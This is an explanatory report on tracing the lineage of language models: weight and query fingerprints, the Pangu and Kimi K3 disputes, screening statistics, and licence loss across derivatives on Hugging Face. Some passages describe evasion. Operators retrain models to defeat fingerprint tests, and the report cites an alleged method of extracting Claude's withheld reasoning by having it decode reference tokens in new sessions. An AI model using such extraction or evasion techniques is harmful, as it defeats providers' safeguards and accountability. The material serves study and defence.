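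The fingerprint identified the correct base model for all 76 derivatives in the test, which came from six base models and included quantized, fine-tuned and merged versions. With a sample of this size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%. The test also included no pruned or distilled models, and no models whose base was missing from the six candidates. In a separate comparison, a pruned derivative of Llama 3.1 scored only about 0.3 against other members of its family.

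Removing a model's refusals also weakens the fingerprint. Two models altered this way scored 0.47 and 0.50 against their base model, still far above the scores of unrelated models. This is encouraging for tracing the thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face, but it rests on only two examples, and Xu and Sheng haven't tested attacks aimed at the fingerprint itself.

### From pairs to a family tree

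Testing every pair in a collection sorts the models into families, but it doesn't show which models descend from which within a family. Zhu and colleagues' test gives the same kind of result for a parent and child as for two siblings. Zhang and Goldstein say that their method can't determine which of two relatives is closer to a third. Both teams leave reconstructing full family trees to future work.

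The distances between weights can supply part of the missing structure. Suppose someone fine-tunes model A to make B, and someone else fine-tunes B to make C. With so many weights, two separate rounds of fine-tuning will usually move them in nearly unrelated directions, so the distances combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

distance(A, C)² ≈ distance(A, B)² + distance(B, C)²

If model B is 3 units from model A, and model C is 4 units from B, then C is about 5 units from A. An examiner who connects all the models using the shortest total length of links will join A to B and B to C, but not A to C. The same procedure works for larger families, as long as nobody has shuffled or rescaled the weights or the examiner has first reversed those changes.

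The links have no direction, however. The same three distances would result if C came first and A last, or if A and C both derived from B. Publication dates help establish the order, but a repackager may upload an old model after its derivatives. A missing intermediate model leaves a longer link. A merged model has several parents, so its family isn't a tree.

Changes to a model's structure sometimes show which of two models was derived from the other. Zhang and Goldstein found that Solar consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by its last 24. Since Mistral has 32 layers, the middle 16 appear twice. A model trained from scratch would be very unlikely to contain two copies of the same layers, so Solar must be the derivative.

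### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model it said it had developed itself. MoE stands for mixture of experts, a design with many parallel feed-forward networks (the experts), only some of which process each token. On 4 July, a group called HonestAGI published a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling, which means copying the layers of an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and continuing to train it.

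*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares two models by a simple measure, how widely the weights vary in their attention tables. Each transformer layer has four of these tables, known as Q, K, V and O, and Yoon and colleagues calculate the standard deviation of the weights in each. Plotting the standard deviations from the first layer to the last gives four curves per model. Yoon and colleagues adjust each curve to the same average and spread, then calculate the correlation between the two models' curves.

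The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward layers of Pangu and Qwen also had similar curves. As a check, the paper shows that the curves change little in several known derivatives, including a mixture of experts that Alibaba upcycled from one of its own models.

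Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab acknowledged using other open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*), but code is separate from weights. It also said that it had properly licensed and labelled all such components (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). By then, the analysis had disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

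The measure has a serious weakness as evidence of copying. It reduces a table of millions of weights to one number and ignores where each weight is. Randomly shuffling the weights within each table would ruin the model but leave the score unchanged. A high correlation therefore shows that two models have similar curves, but not that any particular weight in one came from the other.

Similar curves can have causes other than copying. Yoon and colleagues say the curves reflect a model's architecture as well as its training history. Two developers who choose similar designs and training settings might therefore get similar curves, and Yoon and colleagues don't test independently trained models that resemble each other as closely as Pangu and Qwen do. Correlations within the Qwen family alone ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. A correlation of 0.927 is unusual among the twelve models compared, but twelve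 are too few to convert it into a probability of copying.

The measure caught 99% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison on LeaFBench, so the Pangu result is a good reason to investigate. But LeaFBench contains no enlarged models, so the comparison did not test the measure on upcycling, which is what HonestAGI alleged.

Comparing individual units would have given much stronger evidence, and anyone could have done it because both models' weights were public. Zhu and colleagues' test could have checked whether units in Pangu's experts matched units in Qwen's feed-forward layers. The two models use different tokenizers, but Zhang and Goldstein's method can handle that by comparing the tokens the models share. A p-value like those for known derivatives would have been close to conclusive evidence of copying. Finding no match would have supported Huawei,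 though it wouldn't have ruled out an unusually thorough disguise.

Huawei could have provided better evidence of its innocence from its own records. When a model is trained from scratch, its first predictions are almost random, while an upcycled model starts with much of what its parent learned. With the original random weights, a few early saved versions and the training logs, an outside examiner could have checked which had happened, and repeated a short stretch of the training to confirm the records were genuine.

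## Recognising an altered copy by questioning it

Huawei published Pangu's weights, but most companies and agencies never disclose the weights of the systems they run. Someone who wants to know which model the immigration agency's assistant was built from will usually have to send it prompts and study the answers. Triggers are also checked with prompts, but they work only if the base model's developer inserted them before release. Other tests rely on patterns that a model picks up in ordinary training, so the developer doesn't have to insert anything.

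The examiner can study an open-weight base model as closely as necessary, so how well they can compare it with the model behind a suspect service depends on whether that service returns token probabilities or only text.

### Comparing answers with those of unrelated models

Two models may give the same answer because one descends from the other, or because the prompt has only one sensible answer. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, separate these cases with control models, which are known to be unrelated to the suspect model. They send many prompts to the suspect, the candidate base model and the controls, and record the next token from each. The test reports descent only if the suspect agrees with the candidate more often than with every control, by a margin too large to be chance.

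Suppose the agency's assistant gives the same next word as Llama on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and as the most similar control on 480. Each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so the 14-point gap is convincing. A fixed agreement threshold would not work, because heavy fine-tuning lowers agreement and easy prompts raise it.

The test needs only text output from the suspected copy, one token per prompt. On more than 600 models with up to four billion weights, it found 80 to 90% of the derivatives, and 90 to 95% of the models it flagged were derivatives.

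The result depends on which models serve as controls, because it shows only that the suspect is closer to Llama than to those models. If the real parent is a close relative of Llama that was not among the controls, the examiner may well identify the wrong model.

### Prompts that leave a model undecided

Most good models complete many everyday prompts in the same way, so those prompts do little to identify a copy. LLMPrint, the method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), uses prompts for which the base model gives two words almost equal probability. Each prompt starts with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary". The method then picks two similar words, such as "cat" and "dog", and adds 20 tokens that a search program adjusts until the base model gives one word a slightly higher probability than the other. An unrelated model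 is unlikely to be so evenly balanced between the same two words on that prompt.

The program tries to minimise

loss = −log σ(a − b) + 0.5 × |a − b| + max(0, log Σe^z − a)

Here a and b are the base model's raw scores for the preferred word and the other word, z is the score of each token outside the pair, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. As the preferred word's lead grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases, and they balance when the two words are nearly tied. The last term is zero only if the preferred word is at least as likely as all the tokens outside the pair combined. This term keeps a third word from becoming the most likely answer after a little fine-tuning.

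Hu and colleagues make 300 of these prompts for each base model. For Llama 3 8B, this took about 60 hours on one graphics processor. The examiner then checks which word of each pair the suspect prefers. If the service returns probabilities, one query per prompt is enough, and a list of the top 20 tokens works almost as well as the full list. If the service returns only text, the examiner sends each prompt 100 times and counts how often each word appears, which takes 30,000 queries in total. To set the threshold, the team measured how often 13 unrelated models matched the base model's preferences. A suspect counts as a derivative if its match rate is at least 1.64 standard deviations above their average.

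The team tested 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantized models from Hugging Face, all derived from five base models. For each base model, the derivatives of the other four served as the unrelated models. Using token probabilities, LLMPrint identified 88 to 97% of the derivatives, depending on the base model and the kind of change, and wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of the unrelated models. Using text alone, it identified 81 to 98% and wrongly flagged at most 1.5%. It also identified 64 of 70 merged models that had Llama 3 8B as a parent.

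Hu and colleagues attribute the misses to damage, because the missed derivatives had often lost much of their general ability. This fits the Mistral derivatives, which had dropped by about 20 percentage points on their worst benchmark. But the missed derivatives of a small DeepSeek model had dropped by only five or six points, so a product that works quite well could also escape detection.

An operator who wants to hide can do much more. Hu and colleagues simulated attackers who retrained their models to evade the test:

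| What the attacker knows | Share of models still detected |
|---|---|
| The general idea only | 97% |
| The method, its settings and the opening instruction, but not the word pairs | 17% |
| The exact prompts and word pairs | 0% |

They say a real attacker would not have all the knowledge in the middle row. But they have published their code, and the opening instruction is in the paper, so a determined operator could easily get it. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test that needs only text from the suspect, avoids the problem by covering only providers who don't adapt the model or its interface to evade detection. An honest operator's standing instructions could also block these prompts, as they can block triggers.

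### Models that learned from the same texts

Models can also resemble each other because they learned from the same texts. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, measured how strong this effect is. They gave 32 open-weight models 250 unfinished prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and listed the 20 most likely next tokens for each. For every prompt, they compared two models' lists:

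overlap = number of tokens on both lists / number of tokens on either list

Two lists of 20 tokens that share 10 have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. The score for a pair of models is the average overlap across all prompts. Since some tokens are common whatever the prompt, Wu and colleagues also calculate a corrected score by subtracting the overlap between answers to different prompts.

| Relationship between the models | Average score | Corrected score |
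|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Base model and fine-tuned derivative | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same family, different size | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models that had never shared weights scored at least as high as base models and their derivatives. The top row comes from a single family, Pythia, but other organisations' models trained on the same public text collection, including one that wasn't a transformer, also scored far above unrelated models. A high score is therefore weak evidence of copying unless the examiner can rule out shared data, and Wu and colleagues say it should not serve as standalone proof.

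The scores in the table come from values near the model's last layer, which an examiner can read only with the weights. A second version uses the model's final list of likely tokens, so it works on services that return one. A pair from the same family scored higher than a pair from different families 90% of the time with the full list, and 87% of the time with only the top five tokens. Wu and colleagues report these rankings instead of true and false positive rates because scores for different relationships overlap too much for a fixed threshold.

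The method is better at narrowing down a list. For five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, the team ranked 33 candidate base models, again using the values near the last layer. The true base model came first once and second four times. When the team removed it from the candidates, a close relative came first every time, so an examiner whose list lacks the true base model will still get a plausible but wrong model.

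Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the confusion over shared data by using the order of the training texts instead of their content. Developers normally shuffle their texts at random, and a trained model predicts the texts from late in its training slightly better. The examiner checks whether the suspect model gives higher probabilities to texts from late in the base model's training. A model that someone else trained on the same texts in another order should not show this pattern. Because the order is random, the examiner can calculate how often chance would produce a pattern at least as strong.

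The test was tried on more than 40 fine-tuned derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose developers have published their training data. In all but six cases, the p-value was about one in 100 million or lower. The examiner sets the false positive rate by choosing the p-value threshold.

The test requires the probabilities the suspect model gives to the training texts, and a record of the order in which the original model was trained on them, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues also have a version that works from the suspect's text alone. It needs only a few hundred tokens, but the developer must repeat the last part of the training run several times with the texts in new orders. This would be expensive for a large model.

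### Searching a platform and checking one suspect

Suppose a regulator wants to find every service built on a particular base model. It tests 100,000 candidate services, of which 1,000 are built on that model. The test flags 90% of those 1,000 (its true positive rate) and 1% of the others (its false positive rate).

correct accusations = 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

wrong accusations = 0.01 × 99,000 = 990

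More than half of the models that the test flags as derivatives are actually unrelated. The test wrongly flags only 1% of unrelated models, but there are so many of them that this 1% outnumbers the derivatives.

The same test is much more useful for checking a suspect that the regulator already has reason to investigate. The general rule is

odds after a match = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

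The ratio here is 90. In the mass search, the odds before the test are 1 to 99, so a match raises them to 90 to 99, slightly worse than even. Suppose instead that a former employee tells the regulator that a firm used Llama, and the regulator puts the chance at 50% before testing. A match then raises the odds to 90 to 1, a chance of about 99%. If there is no match, the chance falls to about 9%. The prior suspicion must come from separate evidence. A regulator that picks a firm because it matched in the mass search can't count that match again as confirmation.

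Mass screening can still cut the number of firms the regulator has to investigate from 100,000 to 1,890. The regulator could then demand those firms' weights. Zhu and colleagues' method of comparing weights has a false positive rate low enough to settle most of these cases. Publishing the list without this comparison would harm 990 innocent firms.

Screening can also show roughly how many derivatives exist, even if it can't reliably identify them. If x is the number of derivatives, the test should flag 0.90x + 0.01(100,000 − x) suspects, and 1,890 flags give x = 1,000. This works only if the regulator knows the false positive rate precisely. If the true rate were 1.5%, the same 1,890 flags would mean only about 440 derivatives.

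Published error rates are rarely that precise. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, LLMPrint flagged none of 373 unrelated fine-tuned models, but this is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.8%. At that rate, the regulator would wrongly accuse about 800 of the 99,000 unrelated suspects. The 373 models also came from four other base models, a much narrower range than a real platform offers. The number of queries is another obstacle, since 30,000 for each of 100,000 suspects comes to three billion.

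The figure of 90 to 95% correct accusations from Nikolic and colleagues doesn't apply to a mass search either, because it depends on how common derivatives were in the test set. Suppose half the suspects in a test set are derivatives, and a test catches 85% of them with 92% of its accusations correct. Its false positive rate is then about 7%. In the regulator's search, the same test would make 850 correct accusations and about 7,300 wrong ones.

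The training-order test could handle the search. At a threshold of one in 100 million, the expected number of wrong accusations among 99,000 unrelated suspects is about 0.001. But the regulator would need to know the base model's training order and get token probabilities from every service.

### When only behaviour is passed on

None of the weight comparisons can reveal distillation if the student started from its own random weights. Distillation also makes descent a matter of degree, because a developer might train the student on a thousand of the teacher's answers or a hundred million, mix them with other data, and use several teachers.

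Distillation is common and often legitimate. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Disputes arise when a developer distills a competitor's model without permission.

Wu and colleagues tested whether distillation leaves a recognisable trace in a model's answers. They used DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1, as the teacher. The service returned no probabilities, so the team sampled 24 first tokens for each prompt. They then measured how often 13 smaller models had the same top answer as the teacher.

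| Model | Distilled from R1? | Agreement with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | No | 86% |
| InternLM 2.5 7B | No | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B and 14B | Yes | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 83% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Yes | 79% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Yes | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 69% |

The distilled models don't stand out as a group, because several models that DeepSeek had no part in making agree with its model just as often. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because Chinese labs train on similar data. The trace of distillation appears only in a comparison of the distilled Llama model with ordinary Llama, where distillation seems to have raised agreement by ten points. Outsiders can make this comparison only if they have the model from before distillation, and a developer that trains its own model from scratch may never publish that version.

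A model can also appear to be distilled from another because it was trained on public text the other model wrote. People post answers from ChatGPT and Claude on the web, and a developer that collects web pages will train on some of them without sending either model a prompt. The developer's model may then pick up phrases from ChatGPT or Claude, or give the wrong name when a user asks who made it.

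A teacher's provider could get better evidence by adding traceable marks to the teacher's answers. The work on watermarks for open models shows that a student can learn a text watermark from its teacher, although rewording the answers before training would weaken it. The provider could also give suspicious accounts a few distinctive answers that nobody else receives. If a model later repeated them, it would be hard to explain the match by public text or shared data.

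A closed model's provider can also see from its request logs who collected many answers, but not what happened to the answers afterwards.

### The accusation against Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, senior White House official Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling American models to build it. He named Claude Fable 5 as a target, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Fable is a closed model, so the accusation concerned its answers, not its weights. Even if the accusation is true, K3 would not be a derivative of Fable in the way that Vicuna is a derivative of Llama.

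Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Kratsios also said Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Evidence about chips would not show where the training data came from.

Outside experts objected that Kratsios had not justified the claim. According to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, some called it "political" and "reckless", and they pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted. This objection concerns whether distillation is theft, not whether it happened. Moonshot could have broken Anthropic's terms of service without infringing any copyright.

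Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. The timing is a good argument against Fable's answers having shaped K3 from the beginning, but it doesn't rule out a short final round of training on them. It also doesn't apply to older Claude models, which Moonshot could have used for months.

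Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of this in February. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Particle News put Moonshot's share at 3.4 million and reported that Anthropic had identified the labs from network addresses, details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them.

Anthropic gave much more detail in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot and described how the company obtained Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic normally withholds. Claude's service returns a coded reference in place of the full reasoning. Moonshot allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text for use as training data.

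If this account is accurate, it is strong evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, but weaker evidence for what Kratsios said. The passage on Moonshot names Anthropic's Opus models and not Fable, although the report mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Anthropic lists the Qwen versions that benefited in Alibaba's case, but for Moonshot it refers only to "its models". Some of the 23 million exchanges may also date from after K3's launch. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and is the only party with the logs.

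Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. It counted almost 300,000 such requests from 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) distinguishes this from distillation, since Claude would be doing the customer's task and not just supplying training data. An examiner who questioned Kimi through Moonshot's own service might find a close match with Claude simply because Claude had written the answers. A reliable test would have to run K3's weights on a machine that Moonshot doesn't control.

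林 reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the September allegations. China's commerce ministry had already rejected as unfounded similar claims that American security agencies made against six Chinese companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies' disclosures nor Anthropic's measure how much the wider Chinese industry relies on distillation.

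The dispute combines several claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence made public | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot collected millions of Claude's answers through disguised accounts | Anthropic's counts and its description of the accounts | An independent check of Anthropic's logs |
| Moonshot trained on them | Anthropic's account of how Moonshot extracted the reasoning | Moonshot's training data |
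| The answers went into K3 | Anthropic's statement about Moonshot's models in general | K3's training records, or distinctive answers planted in advance |
| Some came from Fable | Kratsios's statement | Anthropic's logs, by model and date |
| K3 owes much of its ability to them | Anthropic's finding that fewer exchanges can bring significant gains | Training comparable models with and without the answers |

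The amount of proof needed depends on what it will be used for. Anthropic needs to establish only the first claim to close the accounts. A government would need good evidence for all five claims to restrict K3 itself as a copy of Fable, and the public evidence for the last three is thin.

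## How licence terms and lineage records fade from copy to copy

An uploader may state what a model was made from, so an examiner doesn't always need a test to find out. Hugging Face builds each model's page from README.md, a text file the uploader supplies. The file's header has optional fields for the licence and the base model.

According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a derivative's page shows the base model its uploader declared, and visitors can search for everything derived from a given model. The platform recognises four relations (fine-tuned, adapter, quantized and merged) and tries to infer the right one if the uploader doesn't state it. For a merge, the uploader lists all the parent models.

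Each new uploader chooses whether to fill in these fields. Some software adds part of the header automatically (Hugging Face, *Model Cards*), but publishers don't have to provide a description at all (Hugging Face, *LLM Course documentation*). *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face declared a base model in August 2025. Some of the others had none to declare, because their developers trained them from scratch.

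### What licences ask of a derivative

Permissive licences such as MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause let people use, change and sell a model for almost any purpose. Anyone who redistributes it must include the licence text and keep the copyright notice and attribution.

Use-restricted licences also ban certain purposes. OpenRAIL licences, for example, can rule out surveillance or disinformation, and they require people who publish derivatives to pass the restrictions on. Meta's Llama licences do something similar through an acceptable-use policy. The bans vary between licences. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found that people writing new responsible-AI licences had added, dropped and reworded clauses.

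Some licences restrict what developers can name derivative models. Meta's Llama 3.2 licence requires any published model made or improved with Llama to have a name that starts with "Llama". Every copy of Llama must also include a notice file that names the licence and Meta. The naming rule also applies to models trained on Llama's outputs, including distilled ones. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences banned this use of outputs, and that Meta has allowed it since Llama 3.1, provided the new model's developer credits Llama.

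In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had permissive licences and 21.2% had a use policy. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen but doesn't mention it in Qwen's model pages or licences.

A use policy that isn't part of the licence may not bind anyone. Apache-2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use, and Chae and colleagues argue that a separate policy can't revoke those rights. American courts have also been reluctant to enforce terms that users had no clear notice of. Even restrictions inside a licence are legally uncertain, because these licences rely mainly on copyright, which requires a human author, and no court has settled whether model weights qualify for it.

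### An audit of two million model pages

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often use restrictions survive on the pages of derivatives. In October 2025, they collected data on 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face. They identified 1,033,781 derivation links from header fields, tags, descriptions and clues in names, such as the ending "-GGUF" on many quantized copies. In a sample checked against GPT-5's reading of the same pages, about 94% of their links were correct, and they had found about 94% of the links that GPT-5 found.

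A program then searched the licence texts for use restrictions by looking for prohibitions such as "must not" near words for harmful uses, such as "surveillance" or "malware". It found restrictions on 1,916 models that had no parent in the data. Xu and colleagues started from these models and followed the links for up to ten hops, which led to 133,812 descendants.

The share of descendants that still visibly carried a use restriction halved every 1.31 hops:

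share still visible = 0.5^(hops / 1.31)

This gives 0.5^0.76, or about 59%, after one hop, about 35% after two and about 20% after three. These values come from a fitted curve, but the curve matches the data closely. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all showed large losses.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could work out from public pages which terms apply to a model. They put each descendant in one of four audit states.

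| Audit state | What the public pages show |
|---|---|
| Decidable | Enough about the model and its ancestors to determine whether restrictions apply |
| Inconsistent | A permissive licence, although an ancestor has an OpenRAIL-type licence whose terms should carry over |
| Undecidable: missing | No recognisable licence for the model itself |
| Undecidable: ambiguous | A licence for the model, but none for one of its ancestors; or a merge of restricted and permissive parents with too little evidence to reconcile them |

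If someone fine-tunes Llama and leaves the licence field blank, the new model's licence state is "missing". If someone else quantizes that model and labels the copy MIT, the copy's state is "ambiguous", because nobody can tell what entitled the second uploader to choose MIT. One blank field can therefore leave the licence status of a whole branch of descendants undecidable.

The auditable share is the share of models in the first two states:

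auditable share = 1 − share missing − share ambiguous

It was 0.38 after one hop, rose above 0.5 at times between hops two and four, and fell to 0.26 at hop six and 0.09 at hop seven. The rise may mean that people prefer to build on models with well-documented pages.

These figures measure something different from the 59%, 35% and 20%. An OpenRAIL derivative relabelled as MIT has lost its visible restriction but can still be auditable, because anyone can see that its licence contradicts its parent's. The visibility figures count each pair of source and descendant, while the auditable share counts each descendant once.

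Xu and colleagues define the governance horizon as the point where the auditable share falls to 20% or less, and they put it at seven hops. That figure makes the records seem more durable than they are, because most derivatives are only a few hops from their source, and with a cut-off of 40% the horizon is a single hop.

The audit covers only one platform on one date and leaves out repositories with restricted access. It would also miss the firm in the invented example, which never uploaded its model. The program detects restrictions using fixed rules. In a test on 200 licences, it found 81 of the 89 that restricted use and wrongly flagged three of the other 111.

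Missing evidence doesn't prove a breach. An uploader who leaves the licence field blank may still obey every term, and the original restrictions may still apply in law. An auditable page can also be wrong. The "inconsistent" state covers only OpenRAIL-type licences, so a Llama derivative relabelled as Apache-2.0 can count as decidable, even though Llama's licence also has terms that should carry over.

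### Why Python packages keep more of their terms

Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, to see whether all open ecosystems lose restrictions this way. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derivative works to use the same terms. They graded the licences of packages that depend on these, directly or indirectly, from 0 (permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL).

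The average grade was 0.53 after one hop and 0.42 after two, and it stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through hop five. It rose to 0.78 at hop six, but only 80 packages were that far away. The loss at the first hop is at least as large as it is for models, but the grade for packages later levels off, while visible restrictions on models keep disappearing.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the way software records its dependencies. A Python package lists the other packages it needs in machine-readable form, and an installer uses the list to fetch them. An author who leaves one out will probably hear from users that the package doesn't work. A fine-tuned model already contains everything it needs from its base model, so it runs just as well if the base model field is empty.

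This explanation is convincing, but the comparison is rough. The PyPI grades measure how strict a licence is, not whether outsiders can tell which terms apply, and few Python packages lack a licence.

### Requiring a declaration

A platform could use rules to fill some of the gaps. In a simulation, Xu and colleagues applied different rules to a random share of the models with missing licences and recalculated the horizon. Under an inheritance rule, a model with no licence takes the strictest terms found among its ancestors. Under a declaration rule, every model must end up with definite terms, and a model with no terms to inherit is treated as restricted.

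| Share of models with missing licences that the rule reaches | Average horizon with inheritance | Average horizon with mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 hops | 7.3 hops |
| 50% | 7.0 hops | 8.5 hops |
| 75% | 8.5 hops | 19.8 hops |
| 100% | over 30 hops | over 30 hops |

Licence inheritance does little until it covers nearly every model, because many models have no ancestor with a usable licence. In a merge, one parent without a usable licence is enough to make the merged model's licence ambiguous. Mandatory declaration also covers these cases, so it starts to help when fewer models are covered.

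The simulation shows how many pages would give an answer, but it doesn't measure whether those answers would be true. Real uploaders who had to choose a licence might pick MIT because it is familiar. If the base model field were also required, an uploader could falsely state that there is no base model.

### Which alterations lose the licence

*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) covers 908,449 models with a declared parent or child and compares four kinds of alteration. The last column gives the share of links in which the parent had a restrictive licence and the child had a permissive one.

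| Alteration | Parents without a licence | Children without a licence | Restrictive licence replaced by a permissive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 4.5% | 56.7% | 1.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 10.2% | 25.9% | 8.1% |
| Quantization | 22.0% | 29.7% | 4.1% |
| Merging | 35.9% | 62.5% | 3.0% |

People who make adapters mostly leave the licence out, while people who fine-tune models are the most likely to replace it. Han and colleagues suspect that developers who have put money and data into fine-tuning consider the result their own work.

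Merging makes a model's history especially hard to follow. The page for NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT-v0.1 names three parents, but Han and colleagues traced the model to 19 ancestors. The ancestors' licences include Meta's Llama 3 terms and one that forbids commercial use. A company that read only the model's page would probably miss that ban.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a 2025 study, also found that licences on Hugging Face tend to change from restrictive to permissive between parent and child models.

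### Labels without licence texts

Models with a licence label often lack the licence itself. In their February 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues traced 124,278 chains from a training dataset through a model to an application on GitHub. They then examined the models, datasets and applications in chains where all three had permissive labels.

| | Number | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
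|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Of 462 permissively labelled models and datasets from 15 of the most followed organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both the licence text and the notice. Jewitt and colleagues think platform design is partly responsible. GitHub developers usually put a licence file in the main folder, while Hugging Face records the licence as a field in the page header.

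The copyright notice helps with tracing because it names the original developer. If application developers kept it, as permissive licences require, anyone who received the application's files could see whose model it used. The team checked 2,104 links between an application and a model that had both licence text and a copyright notice, and the application had kept the notice in only 121 of them (5.75%). They searched for the exact wording and may have missed rephrased notices, but that is unlikely to account for so large a gap.

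### From Hugging Face to GitHub

Use restrictions are also usually lost when a model is built into an application. An earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), collected data on 1.6 million models and linked the popular ones to about 136,000 GitHub repositories. It classified 35.5% of the links between a model and an application as breaking the model's licence terms. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had a use-restricted licence and the application a permissive one. Only 0.4% of applications built on use-restricted models kept that type of licence.

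The 35.5% depends heavily on how the team read the licences. They held that an application must include the terms of a use-restricted model even if the application's own code has another licence. The conflict rate for the same links was 3.2% when they applied the European Union's compatibility table, which wasn't designed for such licences. The higher figure seems closer to what the licences require, but it counts mismatched labels, and a court might not treat each one as a breach.

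*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), a follow-up study, traced 232,270 chains. Use-restricted licences were kept in 4.2% of the steps from model to application, while permissive licences were kept all the way from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a use-restricted licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence had dropped its use restrictions. Someone who adopts one of these applications may never learn that the model's developer banned certain uses.

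These applications keep the model's name more often than its licence terms. The researchers found them by searching Python code on GitHub for full model names, such as microsoft/codebert-base, so each application they studied still shows which model it uses. This kind of search can't identify the model in the immigration agency's product, because that product's code isn't public.

Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Beyond the source code*, argues that licence information doesn't reach the customers of a hosted service either, because the service returns only answers. Unless the host tells customers which model it runs, they have to ask or find out for themselves.

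### Signed model files

Cryptographic signatures could make some of these records harder to fake. To sign a model, a publisher computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who downloads the files can recompute the hashes and check the signature. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification standardises this, and NVIDIA already signs models in its catalogue, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). Checking the signature on download is still a manual step.

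Sigstore, a widely used signing system, gives publishers a short-lived key when they log in with an existing account, and records the signature in a public log. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log shows who signed a file but not which platform distributed it.

A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since the signer approved them. It doesn't carry over to a derivative, because changing a single weight changes the hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that a repackager who quantizes the model can sign the copy, but can sign a tampered copy just as easily. The new signature shows who published the copy, but not which model the copy was made from.

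An examiner can check whether a quantized copy came from particular weights by repeating the quantization on those weights with the same settings and comparing hashes. A match is very strong evidence that it did. Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none published everything an outsider would need to do this. The file format has no field for the software environment used to make the copy, and small differences in how computers round numbers can change the result.

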